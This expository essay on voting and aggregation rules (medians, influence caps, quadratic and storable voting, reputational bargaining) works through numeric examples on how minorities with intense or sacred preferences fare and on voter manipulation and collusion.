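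A limit on individual influence narrows the choice further. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, considers people who choose a point in a space of one or more dimensions and want it as close as possible to their own ideal. Jia requires that the rule be strategy-proof, treat people alike, respect unanimous wishes and shift the result by the same amount as the ideals when they all shift together. Jia also requires that, once the others have reported, one person can move the result only within a bounded region. The only rules that meet these conditions pick the report at a fixed rank along each dimension, and never the lowest or highest. With five residents, the rule must pick the second, third or fourth report. The designer can still favor more days by always taking the fourth, which is 55 here, but can no longer take the highest.

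Under these assumptions, the limit on influence is that a single objector, even a sincere one, cannot overturn the agreement of all the others.

Jia proves that, among strategy-proof rules that treat everyone alike, taking the median in each dimension gives the best worst-case guarantee on the total distance between people's ideals and the result. That total is never more than about 1.55 times the smallest possible. But in this model, two people with the same ideal have identical preferences, so one cannot care more than the other about a particular dimension.

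A related theorem covers groups that choose a range, such as the start and end of a town's quiet hours. Yu (2026), in *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, proves that a rule for such choices is strategy-proof if and only if it has a property called "uncompromisingness", which describes the rule and not the voters. Under such a rule, the result when a person reports honestly always lies between their ideal and any result they could get by reporting something else.

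The example of the five residents shows this property for a single number. Under the median, the resident who wants 100 days gets 50 by reporting honestly and could get 45 by reporting 0. The honest result lies between 45 and 100, as the property requires. Under the mean, the honest result is 58, but the resident can get 100 by reporting 310, so the property fails.

Yu assumes single-peaked preferences over ranges and a rule that depends only on each person's favorite range. If the number of people is odd, the only strategy-proof and efficient rule that treats everyone alike picks the range from the median start time to the median end time. If the number is even, no such rule exists.

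### Trading votes as a form of manipulation

In the bargaining model, a devout community won its weekly day of rest by giving up its say over a power line. Strategy-proof rules tend to prevent such trades. As Jia recounts, Kim Border and James Jordan showed in 1983 that, for a broad class of preferences, strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity consist of a separate rule for each issue. A community that would put 90 of its 100 points on the day of rest then gains nothing from caring so little about the power line.

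People can still trade by misreporting together. Suppose a town has three blocs of equal size and takes the median on each issue. The devout bloc wants 52 days of rest and a power line beside the town, and cares mostly about the rest days. A second bloc wants no days of rest and the line 10 miles away, and cares mostly about the line. The third wants no days of rest and the line beside the town. The medians are 0 days and 0 miles. If the devout bloc reports 10 miles and the second bloc reports 52 days, the medians become 52 days and 10 miles. Both get what they care about most, at the third bloc's expense. The deal depends on trust, because each partner would do better still if it broke its promise and the other did not.

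Theorists would call this pact a manipulation by a group. A designer could require a rule that neither individuals nor groups can manipulate, but in Yu's setting the only such rules either fix one end of the range in advance or respond to only one person's report.

Connections between issues also make manipulation harder to prevent. Suppose a town must settle the hours of AI service it buys, the hourly price and the total bill, which must equal hours times price. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more issues constrain each other like this, a rule is open to manipulation if it meets four modest conditions: it accepts any consistent set of views, always gives a consistent result, treats people alike and does not favor one position over another when the group is divided between two. An AI acting on a whole society's values would face many connected issues, so it could not count on full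 strategy-proofness.

### Treating extreme reports as errors

The median has another justification that doesn't depend on anybody lying. Nakada and Yoshimura borrow it from robust statistics, which looks for estimates that a few bad measurements cannot spoil. They assume single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, and impose three conditions:

- The rule never picks an option that everyone likes less than some other option.
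- It never leaves out an option that might beat a chosen one in a majority vote, given what the voters' favorites reveal.
- The result depends only on the reports that remain after dropping the lowest and the highest.

The median is the only rule that meets all three conditions. The last condition means that the result would be the same if the fifth resident reported 60 or 365 instead of 100.

Whether a rule should ignore how far a report lies from the others depends on what the reports are about. Dietrich and List retell the statistician Francis Galton's story of a country fair where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. A few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median, which was good because those guesses would have been wrong. A resident who wants 100 days without AI is expressing a wish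 rather than estimating a fact, so ignoring how far that wish lies from the others needs another defense, such as the case for majority rule or the need to deter people from faking extreme views.

### Capping each person's influence

On a website where people score thousands of videos, most videos get only a few scores. The median doesn't prevent manipulation there, because a video with one score has that score as its median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proposes an influence cap, under which removing any one voter's scores must not change the result for any item by more than a fixed amount L. Neither the mean nor the ordinary median satisfies this.

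One part of their method does so by starting each item at 0 and letting every voter pull the result toward their own score with equal force, however far away that score is. If everyone gives an item a 5, the result is the cap L times the number of voters, up to a maximum of 5. Reaching 5 takes five voters with a cap of 1 and fifty with a cap of 0.1.

Their full algorithm, Mehestan, also has to put voters who use different scales onto a common one. Allouah and colleagues prove that it recovers a unanimous view once the number of voters scoring each item exceeds

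(8/L) × (largest gap between scores ÷ smallest gap)<sup>2</sup>,

provided any two voters have at least two items in common to which each gives different scores. If the unanimous scores for four items are −2, −1, 1 and 2, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so the threshold is 128 voters per item with a cap of 1 and 1,280 with a cap of 0.1. These numbers are sufficient for Mehestan. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could manage with fewer.

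The loss in accuracy can be much smaller in practice than the guarantee suggests. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, a cap of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and it helped considerably when some voters were malicious.

The cap limits a small community's influence according to its size. If each person can move a score by at most 0.1 points, thirty devout residents can together move it by at most 3, no matter how much they care. The same limit applies to thirty fake accounts. A large group can still prevail through numbers, which a sincerely intense minority by definition cannot do.

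### The price of ignoring intensity

Ordinary ranked ballots also leave out how much people care. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both rank pizza first, steak second and a burger last. Alice slightly prefers pizza, while Bob is a vegetarian and pizza is the only option he can eat.

To measure how much such omissions can worsen the result, Abbaszadeh and colleagues treat voters and options as points in space, with each voter preferring closer options. The best option is the one with the smallest total distance from all voters. The distortion of a choice is the largest possible ratio of its total distance to that of the best option, over all arrangements of points that fit the ballots. When ballots contain only rankings, the lowest distortion that a rule without a random element can guarantee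 is 3.

Now let voters mark a preference as strong. A mark means that the preferred option is at most α times as far away as the next one on the ballot, so α = 0.5 means at most half as far. If marking is voluntary, the best guarantee is still 3, because everyone might leave their ballot unmarked. But ignoring the marks people do make can be expensive. The price of ignoring intensities compares the distortion of the choice made without the marks to that of the best choice made with them. For m options, Abbaszadeh and colleagues prove that in the worst election this price is at least

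3/(2α<sup>⌊m/2⌋</sup> + 1),

where ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m, rounded down. With α = 0.5 and four options, it is 3/(2 × 0.25 + 1) = 3/1.5 = 2.

An election with two voters shows where the 2 comes from. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and marks the preferences for A over B and B over C as strong. The other ranks them C, D, A, B. Suppose a rule that ignores marks picks C. The first voter might be at distance 0 from A and B and distance 2 from C and D, while the second is at distance 1 from everything. The total distance is then 3 for C and 1 for A. A rule that used the marks could have picked A, whose total distance is never more than 1.5 times that of the best option. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives 2. In this arrangement the voter with strong feelings bears the whole loss, because the other voter would have been equally happy with A.

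With ten options the bound rises to about 2.8. However, the calculation assumes every mark is true. It shows how much could be lost by ignoring intensity among honest voters, and a designer would have to weigh that loss against what voters could gain from false marks if marks counted.

### A minority without the defense

An alternative to medians and caps, which can be hard on strong minority views, is to average everyone's values and accept some exaggeration. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) tests this idea on a proposal for self-driving cars. The proposal draws on the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The proposal turns each person's choices into weights on features such as the number of deaths, averages the weights across people, and has the car follow the average.

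A list of weights can be drawn as an arrow. Two people agree about every case if their arrows point the same way, disagree about half if the arrows are at a right angle, and disagree about all of them if the arrows point in opposite directions. Feffer and colleagues simplify by assuming one majority and one minority, each with a single shared arrow, and cases spread evenly in all directions. The minority then wins a share of the disputed cases equal to the angle between the average arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

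If an honest minority of 30% is at a right angle to the majority, the average arrow has components of 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's, so it lies about 23 degrees from the majority. Dividing 23 by 90 gives the minority about 26% of disputes. If the groups are 150 degrees apart, much of the minority's arrow cancels against the majority's, so the average lies only 19 degrees from the majority and the minority wins about 12.5% of disputes. The further a minority's values are from everyone else's, the smaller its share, even without a rule against extreme views.

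Strategic reporting makes this worse. All arrows have the same length, so nobody can claim to care more, but people can misreport their direction. If the groups' true directions are at a right angle and only the minority misreports, its share rises from 26% to about 28%. The majority can respond by shifting its own report about 25 degrees away from the minority, which makes the average exactly what the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium, where each group makes one fixed report and neither could gain by changing it. For a 30% minority, such an equilibrium exists if the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

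| Rule | Minority's share of disputes at 90 degrees | At 150 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Average, everyone honest | 26% | 12.5% |
| Average, only the minority misreports | 28% | 17% |
| Average, both groups misreport (pure equilibrium) | 0% | 0% |
| Median of each weight, everyone honest | 0% | 0% |
| One participant chosen at random | 30% on average | 30% on average |

*A 30% minority in the model of Feffer and colleagues.*

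Replacing a strategic average with the median would not hurt this minority, because it was already getting nothing. In the vote on days without AI, the same change left the fifth resident with 23 fewer days. Under the average, the four neighbors could not cancel that resident's report of 365, because they could not report less than 0. In the arrow model, the majority always has enough weight to cancel the minority's pull. Removing a defense against exaggeration therefore does not by itself protect a minority, since the majority can exaggerate too.

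### Choosing one person at random

Feffer and colleagues also consider the random dictator as a voting rule rather than as a starting point for bargaining. Voters gain nothing by lying, because a report matters only if the voter who made it is drawn, and that voter then wants it to match their real view. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding, however far its views are from the majority's. Among the five residents, the average result over many draws would be 58 days, the same as the mean of their honest reports, and no resident would have a reason to exaggerate.

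But a town that draws once gets 40, 45, 50, 55 or 100 days, and four of its five residents have no effect on the result. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who object that the method leaves too much to chance and may be unsuitable for momentous decisions. They suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may be one such decision. A separate draw for each dispute would even out the luck, but the minority would win random disputes rather than the ones it cared about most. People who want to punish heretics would also get a chance of winning proportional to their numbers.

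## Models of costly signals and quadratic voting

Drawing one voter at random to decide each issue gives a minority its share of wins, but doesn't direct those wins to the issues it cares about most. For that, its members have to show which issues are important to them, and a designer has little reason to believe them unless they give something up to make the claim.

### When a cost separates the sincere from pretenders

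The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic idea in 1973, using education as his example. Suppose employers cannot tell who is able, and a degree teaches nothing useful but takes able people less effort to earn. If the higher wage for graduates is worth the effort only to able people, only they get degrees, and employers can trust a degree as a sign of ability. Likewise, a costly signal of conviction works only if being believed is worth the sacrifice to a sincere person but not to a pretender.

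In the pie example from the bargaining models, B claims that any share below 60% is worthless. Suppose B gets 80% if A believes the claim and half otherwise, and the whole pie is worth $100 to B whether or not the claim is sincere. A sincere B values 80% at $50 and half at nothing, so being believed is worth $50. A pretender values 80% at $80 and half at $50, so being believed is worth $30. If making the claim costs $40, only a sincere B will make it.

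The sincere B bears the whole cost, however, and ends up with $10. The lowest fee that works, just over $30, would leave B with almost $20, while the coin flip for the whole pie was worth $50. The fee also stops working if the pie is worth $200 to a pretender, because being believed is then worth $60 to them and any fee high enough to deter pretenders also deters sincere people.

A fee on claims can leave sincere claimants better off if it deters enough pretenders. Suppose a town can grant only one group a special day. A devout community values it at 90 points, and nine other groups value it at 10 points each. If claims are free, all ten groups apply, the town draws lots, and the devout community can expect 9 points on average. With a fee of 20 points, only the devout community applies, and it gains 70 points after the fee.

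How much people will pay depends on their wealth as well as their conviction, which is one reason states have asked conscientious objectors to do years of alternative service instead. Neither payment nor service tests the content of a conviction. People who sincerely want heretics punished might pay a great deal for it. A sincere community that thinks it sinful to buy a holy day would fail a test that requires payment.

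### Holding out as a signal

Negotiators who pay no fee can signal by waiting, because delay leaves both sides worse off. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul modeled this in 2000, and *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) gives a simple version. Each of two parties is either committed, meaning it will never concede, or flexible, and only that party knows which. When one party concedes, it gets the smaller share of the pie, say 40%, and the other gets 60%. Until then, the pie loses value for both.

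Suppose A has a 2% chance of being committed and B has an 8% chance, and both know these figures. A then concedes at the very start with probability

1 − 0.02/0.08 = 75%.

If A doesn't, both hold out, and each concedes at a steady rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. If the pie loses 5% of its value a month, that rate is 10% a month. A party that waits a month loses 5% of the 40 points it could have now, or 2 points, but has a 10% chance of gaining an extra 20 points, which is also worth 2 points on average. After about 25 months, every flexible party has given in, so if both are still holding out, both are committed and neither ever gets any of the pie.

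In this model, a flexible B averages 55% of the pie's starting value, compared with 40% if everyone knew that B was flexible. The 8% chance that B is sincerely committed thus raises a flexible B's average by 15 percentage points. A committed B who makes the same demand averages slightly less, about 54.8%, because a flexible B can still give in at the end. Holding out eventually reveals who is committed, but most of the flexible B's gain comes from A conceding on the first day.

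Imitating sincere holdouts can be worthwhile even when they are very rare. The chance of an immediate concession depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.2% and 0.8% would also give 75%.

### One reputation in several negotiations

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser model a party, C, who has to maintain the same reputation in two negotiations at once. C bargains with A over one pie and with B over another. Everyone sees every concession, and C is either committed in both negotiations or flexible in both. If C gives in to A, B learns that C is flexible and can wait for C to concede, so C immediately gives in to B too.

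They prove that a flexible C never does better in public than in two separate, private negotiations, and can do worse. C does worse only if A or B starts out as the party most likely to be committed. Suppose the chances of being committed are 8% for A, 4% for C and 2% for B, the pies are the same size, and the shares are again 60% and 40%. In private, C would average 0.4 of a pie against A and 0.5 against B, or 0.9 in total. In public, C's reputation gains it nothing, and it averages 0.8, exactly what it would get if everyone knew it was flexible.

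A loses too, dropping from 0.5 to about 0.44, while B still gets 0.4. If the pie that C and A are dividing is three times as large, C gives in to both A and B at the start with a probability of 29%. B's average then rises to 0.46 because C has more at stake in its bargaining with A.

This suggests that a designer could make people negotiate openly over many matters, so that a pretended principle becomes hard to keep up. But in the model, C is committed either on every matter or on none. A community that will never give up its day of rest but would willingly trade away its say over a power line fits neither type. If its neighbors reason as B does, they will take a concession on the power line as proof that the day of rest is negotiable too.

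### Having a demand verified

*Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) adds to Abreu and Gul's model a court that can check whether a demand is justified. A party with a justified demand never gives in, and goes to court as soon as it has gathered the evidence. A party without one can bluff by threatening court at any time. The opponent can then give in or pay for a hearing, which reveals who is justified.

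Some people still bluff, although the court never mistakes a bluffer for a justified party. Suppose each party demands 60% of a pie, so that 20 points are in dispute, and a hearing uses up 5 of the opponent's points. If the court always rules against a bluffer, the opponent gains 20 points by exposing one, so going to court is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of threats are bluffs. If fewer were, opponents would always give in, and more people would bluff. Bluffing stops once the opponent has held out long enough to look committed. If a hearing used up only 1 point, there would be less bluffing, because opponents would go to court as soon as one threat in twenty was a bluff.

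The option of going to court can also hurt the party that has it. If justified parties usually find their evidence quickly, a party looks more like a bluffer with each month it doesn't go to court. Ekmekci and Zhang find that when evidence arrives fast enough, the dispute ends immediately on the opponent's terms. If both sides can reach the court quickly, there are also equilibria in which neither side's reputation grows and the negotiation can last forever.

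A long-established congregation could quickly produce records of its observance, while opponents of AI imitations of the dead might look insincere just because their evidence takes longer to gather.

### Quadratic voting

Waiting and litigation waste time and money. Quadratic voting instead sells influence at a price meant to make people buy it in proportion to how much they care. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) begins with the example of a park that 10,000 residents value at $100 each and 11,000 would pay $2 each to avoid. A majority vote blocks the park, although building it would produce a net benefit of $978,000.

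Selling votes at a dollar each would not fix this. In another of their examples, Pro would gain $1,000 from a project and Con would lose $50. If each vote changes the chance of success by one percentage point, a vote is worth $10 to Pro, who buys many, and 50 cents to Con, who buys none. If there were a hundred people like Con, the project would do more harm than good, but none of them would buy a vote, so the one person who cares most would decide for everyone.

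Under quadratic voting, v votes cost v² dollars, and the money goes back to all voters in equal shares. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. Someone who already has v votes pays about 2v dollars for each further vote. If a vote changes the chance of winning by p, and winning is worth u dollars, a further vote is worth pu. People therefore keep buying until 2v = pu, which gives

v = pu/2.

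Someone who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If voters can buy fractions of a vote, Pro buys 5 and each Con buys a quarter of one. Twenty Cons would tie with Pro, and twenty-one would win, as they should, because their combined loss would be $1,050.

Only a quadratic price makes the number of votes people buy proportional to how much they care. If v votes cost v³ dollars, people would buy votes until 3v² = pu, where p is the chance that one more vote changes the outcome and u is the dollar value they place on winning. Someone who cared four times as much would then buy only twice as many votes.

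Posner and Weyl apply quadratic voting to Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. They imagine two blocs of voters: supporters of the ban who would pay $6,000 each to get it, and half as many opponents who would pay $20,000 each to stop it. If a vote has a one in a thousand chance of changing the result, supporters buy three votes each and opponents buy ten. With two supporters for every opponent, the opponents win by ten votes to six. The dollar figures are guesses, but they show how a smaller group with stronger feelings could win without claiming to be unable to compromise.

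The price also deters exaggeration. Suppose a quiet day is worth $100 to a resident, and each vote adds one percentage point to the chance of getting it. Half a vote costs 25 cents and brings an expected benefit of 50 cents. If the resident acts like someone who values the day at $1,000, they buy 5 votes, paying $25 for an expected benefit of $5.

### What the quadratic price assumes

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of changing the result with an extra vote. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that this is not exactly true when voters behave strategically, but that the results still approach efficiency as the number of voters grows.

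The assumption causes more problems in small groups, where it can hurt a lone believer. Suppose one resident cares intensely about a day of rest and several others are mildly against it. She knows how unusual she is and the others do not, so she may consider a tie less likely than they do. Posner and Weyl explain that if she cares more than all the others combined, she buys too few votes, and the majority keeps some of its usual advantage. If she cares less than the others combined, they may be overconfident, and she can win when she should lose. In simulations that Posner and Weyl cite, groups of a few dozen almost always get efficient results.

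For quadratic voting to work well, a dollar must also matter roughly equally to everyone. If a dollar matters ten times as much to a poor devout household as to its rich neighbor, and the poor household cares five times as much about the day of rest, it buys half as many votes. Such errors tend to cancel out if convictions are unrelated to wealth. But if a poor congregation faces rich opponents, the errors all favor the opponents, and if the poor are in the majority, an ordinary vote may do better.

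Posner and Weyl reply that the rich could not use quadratic voting to take money from the poor. They imagine a proposal to take a dollar from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to everyone in the richest 1%. Each rich person would pay at most $49 to pass it, which buys seven votes. Each poor person can buy half a vote for 25 cents, and there are fifty poor people for every rich person, so the poor have 25 votes for every seven held by the rich. This answers the worry about transfers of money, but the rich can still outbid the poor over a holy day, where they have no money to gain.

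Another objection applies regardless of who wins. When a decision binds everyone, each citizen can reasonably demand an equal opportunity to influence it. Someone who could afford votes and chose not to buy them had that opportunity, but someone too poor to buy them did not. In the extreme case, this amounts to losing the right to vote.

### Rationing strong claims

A designer can avoid both problems by rationing influence instead of selling it. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 how rationing can make people honest. Suppose a devout community and the rest of its town have ten matters to settle. Each side cares strongly about two, which it values at 9 points each, and values the other eight at 1 point each. If the town asks about one matter at a time, both sides will always say they care strongly.

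Now each side has exactly two "strong" marks to place among the ten matters. A marked claim beats an unmarked one, and a coin flip settles ties. If the other side's marks are equally likely to be on any matter, marking a claim raises the chance of winning it from 40% to 90%. A community that moves a mark from a matter it cares about to one it doesn't gains an average of half a point on the second and loses an average of 4.5 on the first.

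Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked matters grows, the results approach what a designer could achieve by knowing everyone's real preferences. The proof assumes that the designer knows in advance how often people have strong preferences, and that one preference doesn't predict another. A religious community's preferences are likely to fail both conditions. If it has four sacred matters and only two marks, it must leave two of them unmarked, with a 40% chance each, while a group with no strong convictions gets two marks to use on matters it cares little about.

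A budget is more flexible than a fixed number of marks. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, in which each person has a stock of votes and can save them for the decisions that matter most to them. Each additional vote on a decision uses one vote from the stock, however many the person has already cast on it. Quadratic voting with credits also gives everyone the same budget, but casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits. Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, formalize a version for choosing among several options and argue that the efficiency results for quadratic voting with money carry over as the population grows. But their version is not strategy-proof, because a voter can sometimes gain by ranking a compromise above their real favorite.

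### How large a single-issue minority must be

When all voters have equal credits, nobody can get more influence overall, but a group can still concentrate its credits. Suppose each voter has B credits to spend across K yes-or-no issues. A minority that makes up a share s of the voters spends all its credits on one issue. The majority opposes the minority on that issue but spreads its own credits evenly over all K issues.

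Each member of the minority casts √B votes on the issue, and each member of the majority casts √(B/K). The minority wins if

s√B > (1 − s)√(B/K),

which simplifies to

s > 1/(1 + √K).

If one vote cost one credit instead, as with storable votes, each member of the minority would cast B votes and each member of the majority would cast B/K. The threshold would then be 1/(1 + K).

| Number of issues | Share needed with quadratic credits | Share needed if each vote costs one credit |
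|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 24% | 9% |
| 100 | 9% | 1% |

Quadratic pricing is therefore a rule against stubbornness. With ten issues, a sincere group of 15% would win its day of rest if each vote cost one credit, but lose it under quadratic pricing. The same is true for any group between about 9% and 24%.

Quadratic voting is even harder on people who hold several issues sacred. A community that splits its credits equally among three of the ten issues needs 35% of the voters to win them. If it cares equally about all ten, it needs half, as in an ordinary majority vote.

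These thresholds assume that the majority does not respond. To block the minority, each member of the majority has to spend s²/(1 − s)² of their credits on the minority's issue. Against a minority of 30%, that is about 18% of their credits, compared with the 10% they already spend on each of ten issues. Against vegans who make up 5% of the population, it is less than 0.3%. The vegans would need more than 361 issues to beat a majority that spread its credits evenly, and even then they would win only if the majority cared too little to shift a tiny part of their budgets. That condition is close to Yudkowsky's argument for why vegans should win.

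The people who want heretics punished do badly under this rule. If they are 1% of the population, they can beat opponents who spread their credits evenly only if there are more than 9,801 issues, and everyone else can stop them by spending about one ten-thousandth of their own credits on the issue. Counting votes on separate issues also removes the imagined lottery that gave the fanatics their leverage in Yudkowsky's parliament.

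### Pretending to care about one thing, and learning to

A resident with 100 credits who cares equally about ten issues can spend 10 credits on each and get about 3.2 votes per issue, or 32 in all. If the resident pretends to care only about the day of rest and spends everything on it, they get 10 votes there. They gain about 7 votes on that issue and lose 28 on the other nine. If a vote has the same chance of mattering on every issue, they lose about two-thirds of their influence over the things they care about.

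Someone who really cares much more about one issue loses very little. In the earlier example, the devout community gave 90 of its 100 points to the day of rest and 10 to the power line. Its best plan is to cast votes in the same ratio, nine to one. Because each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, the community spends almost 99% of its credits on the day of rest, and its honest report looks almost the same as putting every credit on one issue.

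The price of votes is much less effective against adopted intensity. Suppose a movement persuades the resident with ten concerns to care only about the day of rest. The resident now casts 10 votes on that issue instead of 3.2. Before being persuaded, they would have regretted losing influence over schools and roads, but they no longer care about those issues. For the movement, converting a hundred such people adds as many votes on the day of rest as recruiting 216 more supporters who keep their other interests.

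Quadratic voting limits this gain. With K issues, adopting a single-issue outlook multiplies a person's votes on that issue by at most √K, or about 3.2 for ten issues. With one vote per credit, it would multiply them by ten.

*Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) studies a similar problem in trade. A seller decides before bargaining whether to adopt a cheaper production method, and the buyer cannot see the choice. Suppose the product is worth $100 to the buyer and costs $80 to make the old way or $20 the new way. If the buyer offers $60, a seller who kept the old method would lose money by accepting, so this seller can credibly refuse and holds out for $100. The paper shows that when the saving is large enough, sellers sometimes keep the old method even though switching would save more than it costs. Their refusal to accept $60 is genuine, and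 an auditor would confirm it.

### Would it breed intense groups?

The economist Tyler Cowen made a version of this objection in Marginal Revolution's *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (2015). He argues that politics should encourage better and more reasonable preferences, rather than turn existing preferences into the right outcome. He supports same-sex marriage, but he fears intense minorities more than he welcomes them. He expects that such groups would recruit members and raise money more easily if they could buy their way to power. He also asks whether the inventors of quadratic voting would have chosen the anti-abortion movement as their opening example. He credits the success of the Nordic democracies partly to subtle social pressures against extremism.

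In *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, Posner thinks that if Cowen's worry is that intense groups would disrupt democracy, the opposite is more likely. Under majority rule, a minority that always loses resorts to strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience, while quadratic voting lets it win some of what it wants and partly compensates everyone else. Posner argues that such groups would still try to persuade people, because votes quickly become expensive.

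Posner responds to the worry that moderate people would become extreme by saying that there are no good theories of how preferences change. People who always lose might drop their convictions, but he thinks they are just as likely to give up on the political system.

Posner is right that nobody has shown the effect Cowen fears, but his reply does not rule it out. Under a credit system, groups have a reason to cultivate single-mindedness, whether or not they would succeed. Replacing money with credits to correct for unequal wealth also makes Cowen's objection stronger. When votes cost money, a new convert to a cause who buys more of them has less left for rent and food. Credits are worth nothing outside the vote, so a convert who has stopped caring about every other issue gives up nothing by spending them all on the cause.

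A designer could reduce the incentive by putting fewer issues under one budget, since the gain from adopting a single-issue outlook grows with K. But this would make it harder for sincere minorities to win. With four issues instead of ten, the gain falls from a factor of 3.2 to 2, and the share a minority needs rises from 24% to 33%.

### Swapping votes

Each extra vote on an issue uses more credits than the last, so people can save credits by voting for each other's causes. If one person casts four votes for a park and another casts four for a library, each spends 16 credits. If each instead casts two votes for the park and two for the library, the totals are the same but each spends only 8. Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting. They focus on deals that leave no participant worse off, since self-interested people would refuse any others.

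In *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) calculate that two voters who each care about a single project can both increase their voting power by about 41% (a factor of √2) if each gives half their credits to the other's project.

This can decide whether a small group wins. Suppose a devout community and a group of vegans each make up 17% of the voters, and the other 66% oppose both groups and spread their credits evenly over ten issues. If each group votes only for its own cause, both lose by about 17 to 21, but if each splits its credits evenly between the two causes, both win by 24 to 21. Like the pact between blocs under the median rule, the deal depends on trust or some way of checking ballots.

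It is hard to say whether such a deal is an abuse. The two groups get around the quadratic rule, but they do so by trading votes on issues they care about less for votes on issues they care about more, which is what the credits were for. A ban on swapping would mostly restrict small groups that care strongly about a few issues. Fake accounts are easier to condemn. A person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes on an issue, but could buy 100 by spreading the credits over 100 accounts.

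### Who decides what counts as an issue

The thresholds also depend on the agenda. Suppose one of ten issues is whether to have a weekly day without AI services, and the devout community must make up 24% of voters to win it. An official who dislikes the idea could split it into four questions, on shops, schools, transport and homes. The agenda would then have thirteen issues, and the community would have to divide its credits among four of them and make up 36% of voters to win. The community could respond by asking for many unrelated issues to be added to the agenda, which would leave its opponents fewer credits for each issue.

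Opponents could also threaten something else the community cares deeply about. If somebody proposes closing its school, the community may have to spend half its credits defending it. With eleven issues on the ballot, the community would then have to make up about 30% of voters to save both the school and the day of rest, even if hardly anyone seriously wanted the school to close.

Using money creates a different incentive, because people can profit from votes on issues they don't care about. In one of Posner and Weyl's examples, thirty people vote on a project. Ten buy eight votes each in favor, and the others buy four or two each against. The votes bring in $840, and everyone gets $28 back. A thirty-first resident who didn't care about the project would collect about $27 without buying any votes. Such a person has a reason to put the most divisive questions on the ballot, and a community's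 holy day might be one of them. In a large population, one person's share of the revenue would rarely justify the effort of getting a question on the ballot.

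## Experiments and surveys on reporting intensity and on sacred values

Quadratic voting and storable votes protect a small group only if people cast more votes on the matters they care about more. Real voters may get confused, guess badly or lie, and some believers may refuse to weigh a holy day against a power line. Researchers can most easily check whether votes follow intensity in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides how much each person cares.

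### Intensity assigned by a computer

In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) put 167 students into small committees that voted on two proposals in turn. In most sessions, two members wanted both proposals to pass and three wanted both to fail, so the two would have lost every vote under majority rule. For each proposal, a computer gave every member a value between 1 and 100, and members on the winning side earned money in proportion to their values. Everyone had one regular vote on each proposal and two bonus votes to use on either.

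With storable votes, the minority won about 15% of decisions when each member had a separate value, and between 20% and 25% when everyone on the same side had the same value. Theory predicted 19% and 25%. Sharing a value helped because minority members then used their bonus votes on the same proposal.

Others also lost less from the minority's wins when its members shared values. On a scale where 0 is the total payoff from deciding by coin toss and 100 is the highest possible total, storable votes scored about 2 points above majority rule when members shared values and almost 10 points below it when they didn't. A devout community whose members all care most about the same day resembles the groups with shared values. A loose collection of believers with different priorities would probably win less often, with greater losses for others when it did.

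Few students found the best plan, but most cast more votes when more was at stake. In the sessions with separate values, half of the students broke this pattern in at most 10% of their choices. When Casella and colleagues simulated students who voted at random, every simulated student broke it in more than 30% of choices.

Mistakes reduced the minority's earnings more than the majority's. With separate values, a minority member who always used one bonus vote on each proposal could expect to lose almost 15% of their earnings, compared with less than 4% for a majority member. With shared values, the losses could reach 50% for a minority member and 8% for a majority member. A small group can therefore lose more from a voting rule its members find hard to use.

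The computer assigned these students their values, and a dollar from one proposal was worth the same as a dollar from the other, so none of their own convictions were at stake.

### An extra vote in student elections

Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, studied preferences that people already had. During the 2006 student elections at two Columbia University schools, they asked voters to rate from 1 to 10 how much they cared about each two-candidate contest, and to say in which contest they would cast one extra vote. They had usable answers from 276 voters in General Studies, which had three such contests, and 502 in Columbia College, which had four.

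Most voters (89% in General Studies and 81% in the College) chose a contest they had given their highest rating. Hardly anyone seems to have calculated where an extra vote was most likely to matter. In a statistical model of the answers, a preference for the closest race accounts for only 1% of choices in General Studies and 4% in the College. Many voters did not know which races were close. Of those in General Studies who predicted a winner for president, almost half picked the loser.

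Storable votes are meant for cases like one College contest, in which the losing side cared more. The winner led by 230 votes to 195 among the people surveyed, but the loser's supporters had an average rating of 6.1, against 4.9 for the winner's. They would also have cast more bonus votes, 38 to 30, but far too few to close the gap of 35. The bonus vote would not have changed any result at either school.

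To estimate how often the extra vote might change a result, Casella and colleagues randomly drew 10,000 new electorates of the same size from each school's respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once. With the extra votes that people said they would cast, the less popular candidate won at least one contest in 16% of the General Studies electorates and 11% of the College ones. Under three other plausible ways of using the extra vote, the figures were 14% to 16% for General Studies and 15% to 29% for the College.

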